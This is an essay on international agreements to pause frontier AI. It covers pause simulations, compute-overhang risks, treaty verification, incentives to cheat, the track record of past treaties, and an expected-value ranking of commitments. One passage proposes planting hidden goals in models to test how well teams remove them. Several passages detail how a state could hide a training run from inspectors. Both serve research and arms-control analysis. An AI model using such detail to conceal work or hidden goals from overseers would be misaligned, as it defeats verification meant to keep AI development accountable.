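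*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates how much various pauses might achieve. In the simulation, a leading country starts six months ahead of a follower, which does half as much for safety as the leader. Without a pause, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The results depend on whether the first country to reach that level ends the danger for everyone, for example by using its AI to protect the world, or the second country carries on and faces the same dangers.

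| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | If the second country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses its chips to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The second and third rows differ only in what the leader does with its chips, which changes the figure in the first column by 42 points. A joint pause of 12 months gives 27 per cent, hardly better than the leader pausing alone. In this model the follower makes most of its progress by copying, so it takes a full year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Restraint by one country therefore looks much better here than in the earlier example, where A raised the risk by delaying alone, although the leader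 has no lead left at the end of the year.

Some kinds of restraint increase the risk in the model. If the leader slows down only when its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, and the follower keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because the leader slows down late, when its systems are most powerful, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

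Gan describes the simulation's inputs as illustrative and assumes, in the most important one, that pauses work. In the simulation, a year of ordinary safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the later danger because Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment of how much careful regulation would help. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing ways to use a pause, but not as evidence that safety research would succeed.

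Some people want a much longer pause. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader proposed delaying superintelligence until biological enhancement had made people wiser and more intelligent. One of the scenario's authors replied that enhancing most of humanity would almost certainly take at least 30 years. Plan A's supporters prefer a shorter pause partly because agreements break down and a pause becomes harder to police as technology improves. They add that a long delay would leave the world without AI's help against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

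### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

The most troubling objection is that progress could resume much faster after a pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A creates this risk by holding back software while letting countries keep building data centres. Under the plan, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and about 100 times that amount by 2040.

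The fire in this comparison is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that having ten times as many chips would make the explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have lasted a year without the plan would last about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Researchers would also have published new methods that the agreement barred everyone from using, and anyone who broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

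Stored chips matter more if AI would be less dangerous without a pause, so the people most sceptical about AI risk have the strongest reason to worry about them. If an ordinary race were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the ordinary risk were 10 per cent because a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion, stockpiling chips could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

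A short pause would let far less computing power accumulate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a two-year pause would leave developers with nearly five times as much, which would shorten a year-long explosion to about four months. The world would gain 24 months before the explosion and lose eight during it. That could still be a bad trade, because the lost months are when people could study the most dangerous systems directly.

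The estimates for 2040 are probably too dramatic. In replies to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong, one reader objects that some research takes time however many chips people have. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, a thousand more chips won't shorten it. If such waiting accounts for a tenth of a year-long explosion, the explosion would still take at least five weeks, even if everything else became 600 times as fast. Five weeks would still be alarmingly short for a government, since agreeing on the wording of a hotline can take months.

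There may also be no intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 per cent chance that software progress will keep accelerating after AI automates AI research. That is too high to ignore, but it means the stored chips might be much less dangerous than the fire comparison suggests.

Plan A would make the build-up reversible. The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if either side broke the agreement, the other could switch off or destroy the violator's new chips, returning the world roughly to where it had started.

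Stopping a violator by force would depend on how quickly a government could act and whether it was willing to attack. If an intelligence explosion took a week, a government that spent three days confirming a violation might act too late. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild. Forethought expects this to mean destroying most of the physical economy. If the United States were the violator, China would know that an attack was likely to bring retaliation against its own data centres, and a Chinese leader might well prefer to join the race. By then China would be nearly level with the United States, because Plan A makes research public and narrows the gap in chips, and models of the race suggest that rivals are most tempted to race when they are level.

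Forethought tentatively prefers that countries stop building data centres and let software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be unlikely to agree to destroy chips worth trillions of dollars. Stopping construction would probably also slow the development of new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. The disadvantages are that better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and that with fewer chips developers may turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

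The argument about reversibility seems strong enough to make a limit on chips the better starting point. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would leave less potential for a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended than Plan A would, because it restricts research as well as training. A cap on training runs alone is the worst of these designs in this respect, since companies could keep buying chips and collecting ideas until it ended.

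### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test some of the assumptions on which the two sides differ, even though they can't rerun the AI race to measure the chance of disaster. To find out whether extra time makes AI safer, they could plant hidden goals in existing models and give some teams three months and others a year to find and remove them, without using a more capable model. All the teams would then try their methods on a stronger model they had never seen. If the teams with a year did no better, a pause at a fixed level of capability would probably achieve little.

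A similar trial could measure the danger of stored chips. Researchers could give AI systems the same research problem with one, ten and a hundred times as much computing power, and time how long each took. If ten times the chips made them five times as fast, the warnings about Plan A would look much more serious. If the gain soon levelled off, the main limit on their speed would be the wait for experiments.

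The American rule on rented chips may provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If Moonshot loses its foreign data centres for a year and then gets them back, its next models will show whether it stays a year behind or quickly returns to its old path. A quick return would suggest that its researchers had stored up ideas during that year. Forecasters could also help if the panel asked them about a specific treaty, including what would happen if it collapsed after five years.

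Which game the two governments are in depends mostly on their own estimates of the risk, and neither has published one. If both believed the risk was above the threshold, they would be in a stag hunt and could concentrate on reassuring each other. Each would have a reason to exaggerate the risk, since a frightened rival might slow down, so an estimate would be weak evidence without the test results behind it.

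## Whether countries would keep their promises

In the stag hunt between countries A and B, a promise to hold back helps only if the other country believes it. Few governments trust a rival's promises, so the value of most limits on AI depends on what each side can check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check compliance with rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. It divides the job into four tasks: confirming that a country's declared AI work happened as described, that this work complies with the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared AI work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. To take invented figures, if inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating in known data centres but only 40 per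 cent in hidden ones, a careful cheat would use a hidden one and face a 40 per cent chance of discovery.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that monitor chips and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks.

AI chips could record the jobs they run. Some already have secure boot, which ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model, and inspectors would compare the certificates with the country's declarations. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors test a model without seeing its contents. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But a government that holds the chips could extract their secret keys, or get a manufacturer to build in a flaw.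 In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been certified as highly secure. The existing features would probably not resist a state, and replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that chips send each other, and a trusted computer checks whether the sample matches the work the country declared. A country that wanted to cheat could encrypt the traffic or route it through links the tap doesn't cover. To capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign the networking hardware next to the chips, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. Each country would also fear that its rival had hidden a spying device or an off switch in the equipment. The two countries could agree on one simple, open design and take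 apart randomly chosen devices to check them.

Power meters and similar sensors show how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would re-run random pieces of the declared work to confirm that it happened, then check whether all the declared work together explains the electricity used. This second check is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP that actually takes 1.5 × 10^25. A cheat could overstate this repetition and use the difference for undeclared work. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5 per cent would hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three days. The sensors are ordinary equipment, but researchers have not finished developing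 the methods for interpreting their readings.

Inspectors can also get information from people, and could start almost immediately. In a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly, so that anyone who knew a declaration was false could report it. Interviews might catch employees who try to hide a violation but contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, through spies, intercepted messages and hacking. A government could evade all three by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely, and such a team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

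Scher and Thiergart rely less on new technology, arguing that access can often substitute for it. They say inspectors allowed into data centres could count chips and install cameras within a year, while most tamper-proof devices need several years of development. Baker and colleagues treat cameras and searches for undeclared sites as supplements to the six layers, partly because a determined state could get round them.

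Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. To train a large model, thousands of chips must constantly share corrections to its internal numbers, but a model that answers questions in text needs to send little more than the text. Technicians could divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, and people could keep using existing models, though perhaps not for images or video. The method would fail if researchers learned to train well over slow connections.

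Governments could try some of these tools before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls as a trial. One method would check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

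### A hidden training run

Suppose A and B agree on a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, and B secretly wants to match the largest runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26. At the rate of use MIRI assumes, B would need 100,000 H100s for about two months. If B used its declared data centres, it would have to account to the inspectors for all that work, so it would probably try to hide the chips.

New chips would be hard to divert. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. B could more easily keep back chips it already owned when it signed. The paper cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Some of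 the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. The number B would need is about 2 per cent of those 4.5 million.

Next, B has to house the chips. Together they would draw about 120 megawatts, and satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. But B could spread the chips over 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site of that size. They suggest that splitting the run might cost 30 per cent more, which a government determined to cheat could afford.

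B could also build under the sea or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible underwater, but only in demanding conditions, because large runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Small underwater microphones might pick up the repair work. Technicians could reach the chips much more easily in a mine, and B could pass the construction off as mining.

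The biggest risk to B's secret may be its own staff. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew about B's run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, B would have only about a 5 per cent chance of keeping the secret. With 30 people, the chance would rise to 74 per cent. In reality the chances are not independent, because the same fear of prison can keep everyone quiet.

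A hidden training run at the frontier looks possible but risky, because B would have to avoid detection at every step. A lower limit would make cheating easier. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, B could break it in a weekend with 5,000 H100s at a single hidden site. More efficient training would also help B cheat. If efficiency tripled every year, B could get the same capability after two years with about 11,000 chips instead of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. They reviewed eight proposals for agreements and found that most focused more on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about than on finding hidden ones.

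This makes the start of an agreement especially important. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to find the old ones only once, and governments could make that easier by registering large purchases now. The search would be much larger if ordinary gaming chips could do the same work, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine.

Evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. An unexplained 6-megawatt building might be a frozen-food warehouse. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. These steps would protect innocent countries, but a guilty one could use the delay to finish training a model and copy it elsewhere.

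### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Gan examines this problem of delay with a game added to the pause simulation described in the previous section. A and B have agreed to pause, with A six months ahead. B progresses mainly by copying. If it secretly resumes as soon as the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, so A has up to 12 months to discover the cheating and restart.

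Companies keep installing chips during the pause. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme could move faster the later it began. If both countries kept their word for two years, B would then need only 5.7 months to catch up, even though neither country's AI had improved. Gan describes this shrinking time to respond by saying that agreements have a clock.

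Gan gives a country 2.5 points if both countries pause, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, 1 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If the rival discovers the cheating in time and ends its own pause, the cheater gets 1 point instead of 3.2. A country therefore has no reason to cheat once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because cheating would then earn it an average of about 2.5 points (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as pausing.

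If monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m discoveries a month, and A has w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 per cent when m = 0.383/w, so halving the time to respond doubles the discovery rate needed for that chance. In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m points. At the start of the pause the reduction is 0.86 points, which leaves each country with 1.64. Each is left with 1.04 points at month 18 and 0.70 at month 24, so by then both would rather have an open race.

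The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Other assumptions move that date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| A needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
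| B must match A's safety research | 25.5 |
| B has as much computing power as A, but is still six months behind and copies nothing | Never worthwhile |

The UN panel's figures put China's share of supercomputing power at about a fifth of America's, so the real case probably falls between the first and last rows. If monitoring cost half as much, even the agreement in the last row could at least begin.

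Stopping the growth in chips would help more directly. In Gan's model, B's catch-up time would stop shrinking during the pause if computing power stopped growing, though in practice secret improvements in training methods could still shorten it. This gives negotiators another reason to limit the construction of data centres as well as the size of training runs. A five-year pause like Plan A's, with chips accumulating throughout, would need much cheaper monitoring than this example assumes.

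The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the points and the monitoring costs without evidence about how governments value these outcomes. The model also assumes that every discovery is true and public. It counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it exposes, which may worry governments more. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undiscovered 68 per cent of the time.

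A deeper problem is that Gan's points assume A would really restart. If the game uses the simulation's own figures, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, A would at first rather let B cheat than join the race. B would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. A's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Leaders who are very frightened of a race may therefore need another penalty that they would be willing to impose, such as sanctions.

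### Which breaches would show

The table ranks the main kinds of promise by how easily another country could detect a breach. A hidden training run falls between the easiest and the hardest to detect.

| Promise | How visible a breach would be | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of data centres | High for large sites, low for small ones | Satellite images, power use, chip records |
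| Limit the size of training runs | Medium, with access to data centres | Re-run samples, sensors, whistleblowers |
| Test models before release | Medium for public models, low for internal ones | Published results, tests by outsiders |
| Stop certain research | Low | Staff, large experiments, published papers |
| Keep humans in control of weapons | Very low | Leaks, or evidence after an accident |
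| Use future power with restraint | None until the moment comes | Changes to laws, or seizure of assets held abroad |

Anyone can see whether a company has published a test result, but it's harder to know whether the company tested the same model it released, or tried hard to find its dangerous abilities. To check that the models match, inspectors could run both the test and the public service on secure hardware and compare the models' internal numbers. Scher and Thiergart say researchers have nearly solved this in theory for basic tests, though existing chips may not be secure enough for rival states to rely on. This check would still miss a model that a developer never declared.

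Bans on research are hard to verify because people can develop ideas without a facility that inspectors could find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, few enough that governments could track where they work. That would be intrusive, and a specialist who reported a job at a weather service might be doing banned research there. Large experiments need chips, so monitoring chips would catch some banned research but not the early, small-scale work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing verification methods could help people evade them.

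A promise to keep humans in control of weapons gives inspectors even less to examine. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet experts could distinguish types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts such measurements with AI, for which inspectors have no equivalent. Nobody can tell from a crater whether an officer approved the strike. An army could also show inspectors software that waits for a human decision, then change it after they leave. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be almost impossible to check even if both governments wrote it down. The nuclear promise depends less on checking, because it is worth keeping even if no other country does.

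### What treaties have achieved

Detecting a breach is of little use if nobody acts on it. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined decades of research on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

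Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful outcomes, including an increase in child labour. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, suggests in York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could sign an AI treaty for the same reason.

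Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expelling countries that break the rules, was the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed likely to improve the weaker kinds of treaty. Most current commitments on AI lack it. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed includes it, because members would restrict trade with countries that fail certification. These restrictions also make the scheme look a little more like the treaties that work.

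Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments and people saw as normal, rather than through slower legal processes. If AI treaties work the same way, the Council of Europe's convention may do more good by shaping what governments expect of each other than through the legal duties that further ratifications would create.

The result is an average over many treaties, so it is weak evidence of how one agreement between the United States and China would fare. Researchers can also measure a change in trade much more easily than they can show that a treaty prevented a nuclear war, so a security treaty could be very valuable even if they never found a significant effect.

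According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the closest precedent for a limit on AI may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. START and its successors outlasted the Soviet Union. But in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the latest one, New START, and accused the United States of breaking it. Inspections could not keep Russia in the treaty, but the United States knew when Russia stopped taking part. For AI, an open departure would be much less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other countries could start responding the same day.

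### Pledges without a penalty

Governments have promised so little on frontier AI that researchers have had more company promises to audit. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing and security. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies in 2025 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had disclosed nothing about it, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglected security.

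At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. Publication is easy to check, but Baker and colleagues note that some frameworks contained no real commitments, and that leading companies had sometimes fallen short of promises to invest in safety.

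These pledges bound companies, not states, so they are weak evidence about how governments would behave. A company can go bankrupt if it falls behind, while a government can order all its developers to slow down together. But a company that breaks a public promise may have to answer to a court, and a powerful state often doesn't. The audits do suggest that promises without inspections or penalties will be kept very unevenly, even by organisations that made them voluntarily and in public.

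The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly states can break their promises. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

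In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to visit the laboratory and could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, so by the earlier arithmetic the secret should have come out almost at once. Yet no senior scientist exposed it to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Whistleblower programmes for AI would therefore need to protect people from their own governments, and inspectors should not rely on whistleblowers alone.

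Governments have since tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that had taken more than six years to negotiate, because it thought inspectors would fail to catch cheating and would expose companies' secrets. Opponents of AI inspections can make both arguments, and the second is probably stronger for AI, since a thief who copies the numbers that make up a model has the whole product.

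The lack of inspections also left Soviet scientists suspicious of the Americans. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after joining a delegation that toured American sites in December 1991. Visits need no new technology, so the United States and China could begin by touring a few of each other's large data centres while engineers work on the taps and sensors.

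## How the candidates rank

A promise that countries will probably break may still deserve more effort than one they would certainly keep, if keeping it would do enough good. To compare the two, advocates have to consider how likely a campaign is to succeed, how much good success would do, and how likely governments are to break the promise after making it.

### A formula for expected benefit

One way to combine these is

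V = d × (k × b − (1 − k) × c)

V is the expected benefit of a given amount of effort, say a year's work by ten people. d is how much that effort raises the chance that governments adopt the commitment. k is the chance that they keep it after adopting it, b is the benefit if they do, and c is the harm if they don't. An advocate can measure b and c in any unit, as long as it is the same for every candidate.

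The value in brackets is what the commitment is worth once governments have adopted it, so a commitment does more good than harm when that value is above zero. Multiplying it by d gives the value of campaigning for the commitment. The delay by countries A and B had the same form, with a benefit of 6 points if B followed and a harm of 2 points if it didn't.

Here is an example with invented figures, in which one unit is the benefit of an incident channel that works:

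| | d | k | b | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.078 |
| Halt treaty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0.075 |

An adopted channel would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.78, and multiplying by the 0.1 chance that the campaign brings it about gives 0.078. An adopted treaty would be worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10, or 15, and multiplying by its 0.005 chance gives 0.075. The two campaigns are worth almost the same because the treaty would be worth about 19 times as much as the channel, but the same effort is 20 times less likely to bring it about.

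### How far to trust the answer

The channel's narrow lead means nothing. If the treaty's chance of being kept were 52 per cent instead of 50, the treaty would come first, and nobody can tell 52 per cent from 50 when the treaty doesn't exist yet. Larger errors matter much more:

| Chance that countries keep the halt treaty | V |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.025 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.075 |
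| 60% | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.175 |

The treaty's value falls to zero when k × b = (1 − k) × c, or k = c/(b + c). With a benefit (b) of 40 and a harm (c) of 10, the break-even point is k = 0.2. Below 0.2, a successful campaign for the treaty leaves the world worse off. The channel breaks even at about 0.09, so its supporters can greatly overestimate how likely governments are to use it and still do no harm.

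This break-even point is more useful than V itself because it depends on the ratio of b to c, not on their separate sizes or on d. An advocate who has no idea how many units a halt is worth may still be fairly confident that a kept halt would do four times as much good as a broken one would do harm. In that case, the treaty needs a better than one in five chance of being kept. If the good and the harm would be equal, it needs better than even odds.

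V rises linearly with k, so only the average value of k matters, and uncertainty about k doesn't by itself count against the treaty. It does make research more valuable. Suppose the 50 per cent reflects ignorance, and the true figure is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. An advocate who must choose now gets at most 0.078, by working on the channel. An advocate who could learn the true figure first would work on the treaty if it were 90 per cent and on the channel if it were 10, which is worth about 0.127 on average. The gain of almost 0.05 is more than half the value of either campaign. Real studies of verification never settle the question this completely, but even a partial answer could be quite valuable.

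In the formula, k is the chance that governments would keep the promise in a world where they had agreed to it. People often mistakenly estimate it for today's governments instead. Governments would probably accept a halt only after something had frightened them badly, and frightened governments have more reason to comply. If k were 70 per cent in such a world, the treaty's score would rise to 0.125. But a treaty written in a hurry after a disaster might have poor inspections, which would lower k again.

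The formula also ignores the effect of one commitment on another. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a halt treaty within a few years, and a working incident channel would raise the chance that countries comply with it from 50 to 60 per cent, increasing the treaty's value from 15 to 20. The channel's own benefit would rise by 2 per cent of that difference, or 0.1, from 1 to 1.1, and its score would rise from 0.078 to 0.086. With these figures, most of the channel's value comes from handling incidents, and its support for a future treaty adds a modest amount.

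### What experts have ranked

Experts' judgments could replace some of the invented figures. But different surveys measure different parts of the formula, so their rankings can conflict even when the respondents don't disagree.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* came closest to measuring V. In October and November 2022, the think tank wrote to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, which were more specific than "reduce accident risk" but broader than any single project. This question is more useful to advocates than asking whether a goal is a good idea, because respondents had to consider the chance of success as well as the benefit.

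The ranking is dated because the respondents judged what funding could achieve in a very different political climate, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before the first AI Safety Summit. Rethink Priorities also chose people who knew the longtermist part of the field, which puts great weight on how AI will affect the distant future. A panel of trade negotiators might have wanted to fund different goals.

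In 2024, researchers asked 76 experts about measures to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, and the answers mostly concern b. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing information about security as the most effective measures, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing, depending on the type of risk. Risk assessments before release (70 to 86 per cent) and outside audits before release (62 to 87 per cent) also rated highly. At least 91 per cent thought each measure was technically feasible.

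These percentages show how many experts thought a measure worked, not how well they thought it worked. More people might agree that smoke alarms are effective than that sprinklers are, even though only sprinklers put out fires. The finding on technical feasibility is probably more valuable, because it suggests that the main obstacle to these measures is political. The survey is also two years old, and several jurisdictions now have incident-reporting laws to learn from.

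Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), of the American research institute RAND, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about audits in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They used the Delphi method to survey 24 US-based experts on 11 categories of law and policy in January and February 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others thought. They favored incentives for developers to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, and saw the least promise in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

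The RAND panel judged whether each measure was feasible in the United States as well as desirable, and it became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures over the rounds. It thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. An expert could therefore believe that outside audits work, as most of the 76 did, and still rank them near the bottom of RAND's list.

Mandates have since fared better at the state level than the panel expected. In 2026, within a year and a half of the last round, Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits, though Congress has still not passed a comparable one. Romanosky and colleagues had advised decision-makers to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government, and that advice looks better today than the low ranking of audits. The panel had only 24 participants, so inviting a few different people could also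 have changed the order.

European experts disagreed sharply with the American preference for voluntary measures. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and others in mid-2024. Asked whether EU policy should continue to rely on industry regulating itself, 80 per cent said no. The EU had just adopted the AI Act, so its experts already had a mandatory alternative. The survey also included few people from industry, with two in the first round and one in the second.

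The same survey found large gaps between what respondents wanted and what they expected. A world with robust treaties or international bodies for AI by the end of the decade was desirable to 86 per cent of respondents but likely to only 28 per cent. Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models were desirable to 48 per cent and likely to 9 per cent. Advocates who considered only one of these measures would reach opposite conclusions about whether to work on treaties, depending on which they chose.

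In the largest recent survey, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts what they thought was likely to happen. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80 per cent expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Asked who would bring about a binding framework if one emerged, respondents most often chose the United States and China, through a bilateral agreement. More than 70 per cent thought that a serious accident would make governance more coherent.

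CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, told people to suppose that each event, including an accident, had happened and to rate its effect. Their answers therefore don't show how likely an accident is, or whether anything else is more likely to prompt governments to act. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal nevertheless describe an accident as the trigger for change that respondents considered most likely.

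The respondents' backgrounds may also have affected their answers. Of those who gave details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were at least 65 years old. While 73 per cent called themselves familiar with international relations, only 39 per cent called themselves familiar with technical developments in AI. They answered three months before the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, and that agreement might have made some of them a little more hopeful.

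One of their answers concerns benefit instead. Forty-three per cent said a binding treaty would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of nuclear arms control, which tries to limit the number of countries with the bomb. Anyone who worries about concentrated power should subtract this harm from b, because it would arise even if every country kept its word.

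### Putting numbers on the benefit

Estimates of how much any policy would reduce the danger are rare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best, from a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate assuming that governments and organisations carried on as before, and another assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

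| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

If these experts are right, fairly cheap measures would remove between two-fifths and three-fifths of each of these risks, which limits how much more a halt could achieve over the same period. For example, the package would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 points, while a perfect halt could lower it by at most 21.5, a little over twice as much.

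A halt could still be worth 40 times as much as an incident channel, as the worked example supposed, if the channel by itself lowered the risk by about half a point, roughly an eighteenth of the whole package's effect. That figure isn't absurd. An advocate of a halt could also argue that most of its benefit would come after 2030, or that it would prevent extinction, which is far worse than the study's threshold for a catastrophe. If so, b could be well above 40.

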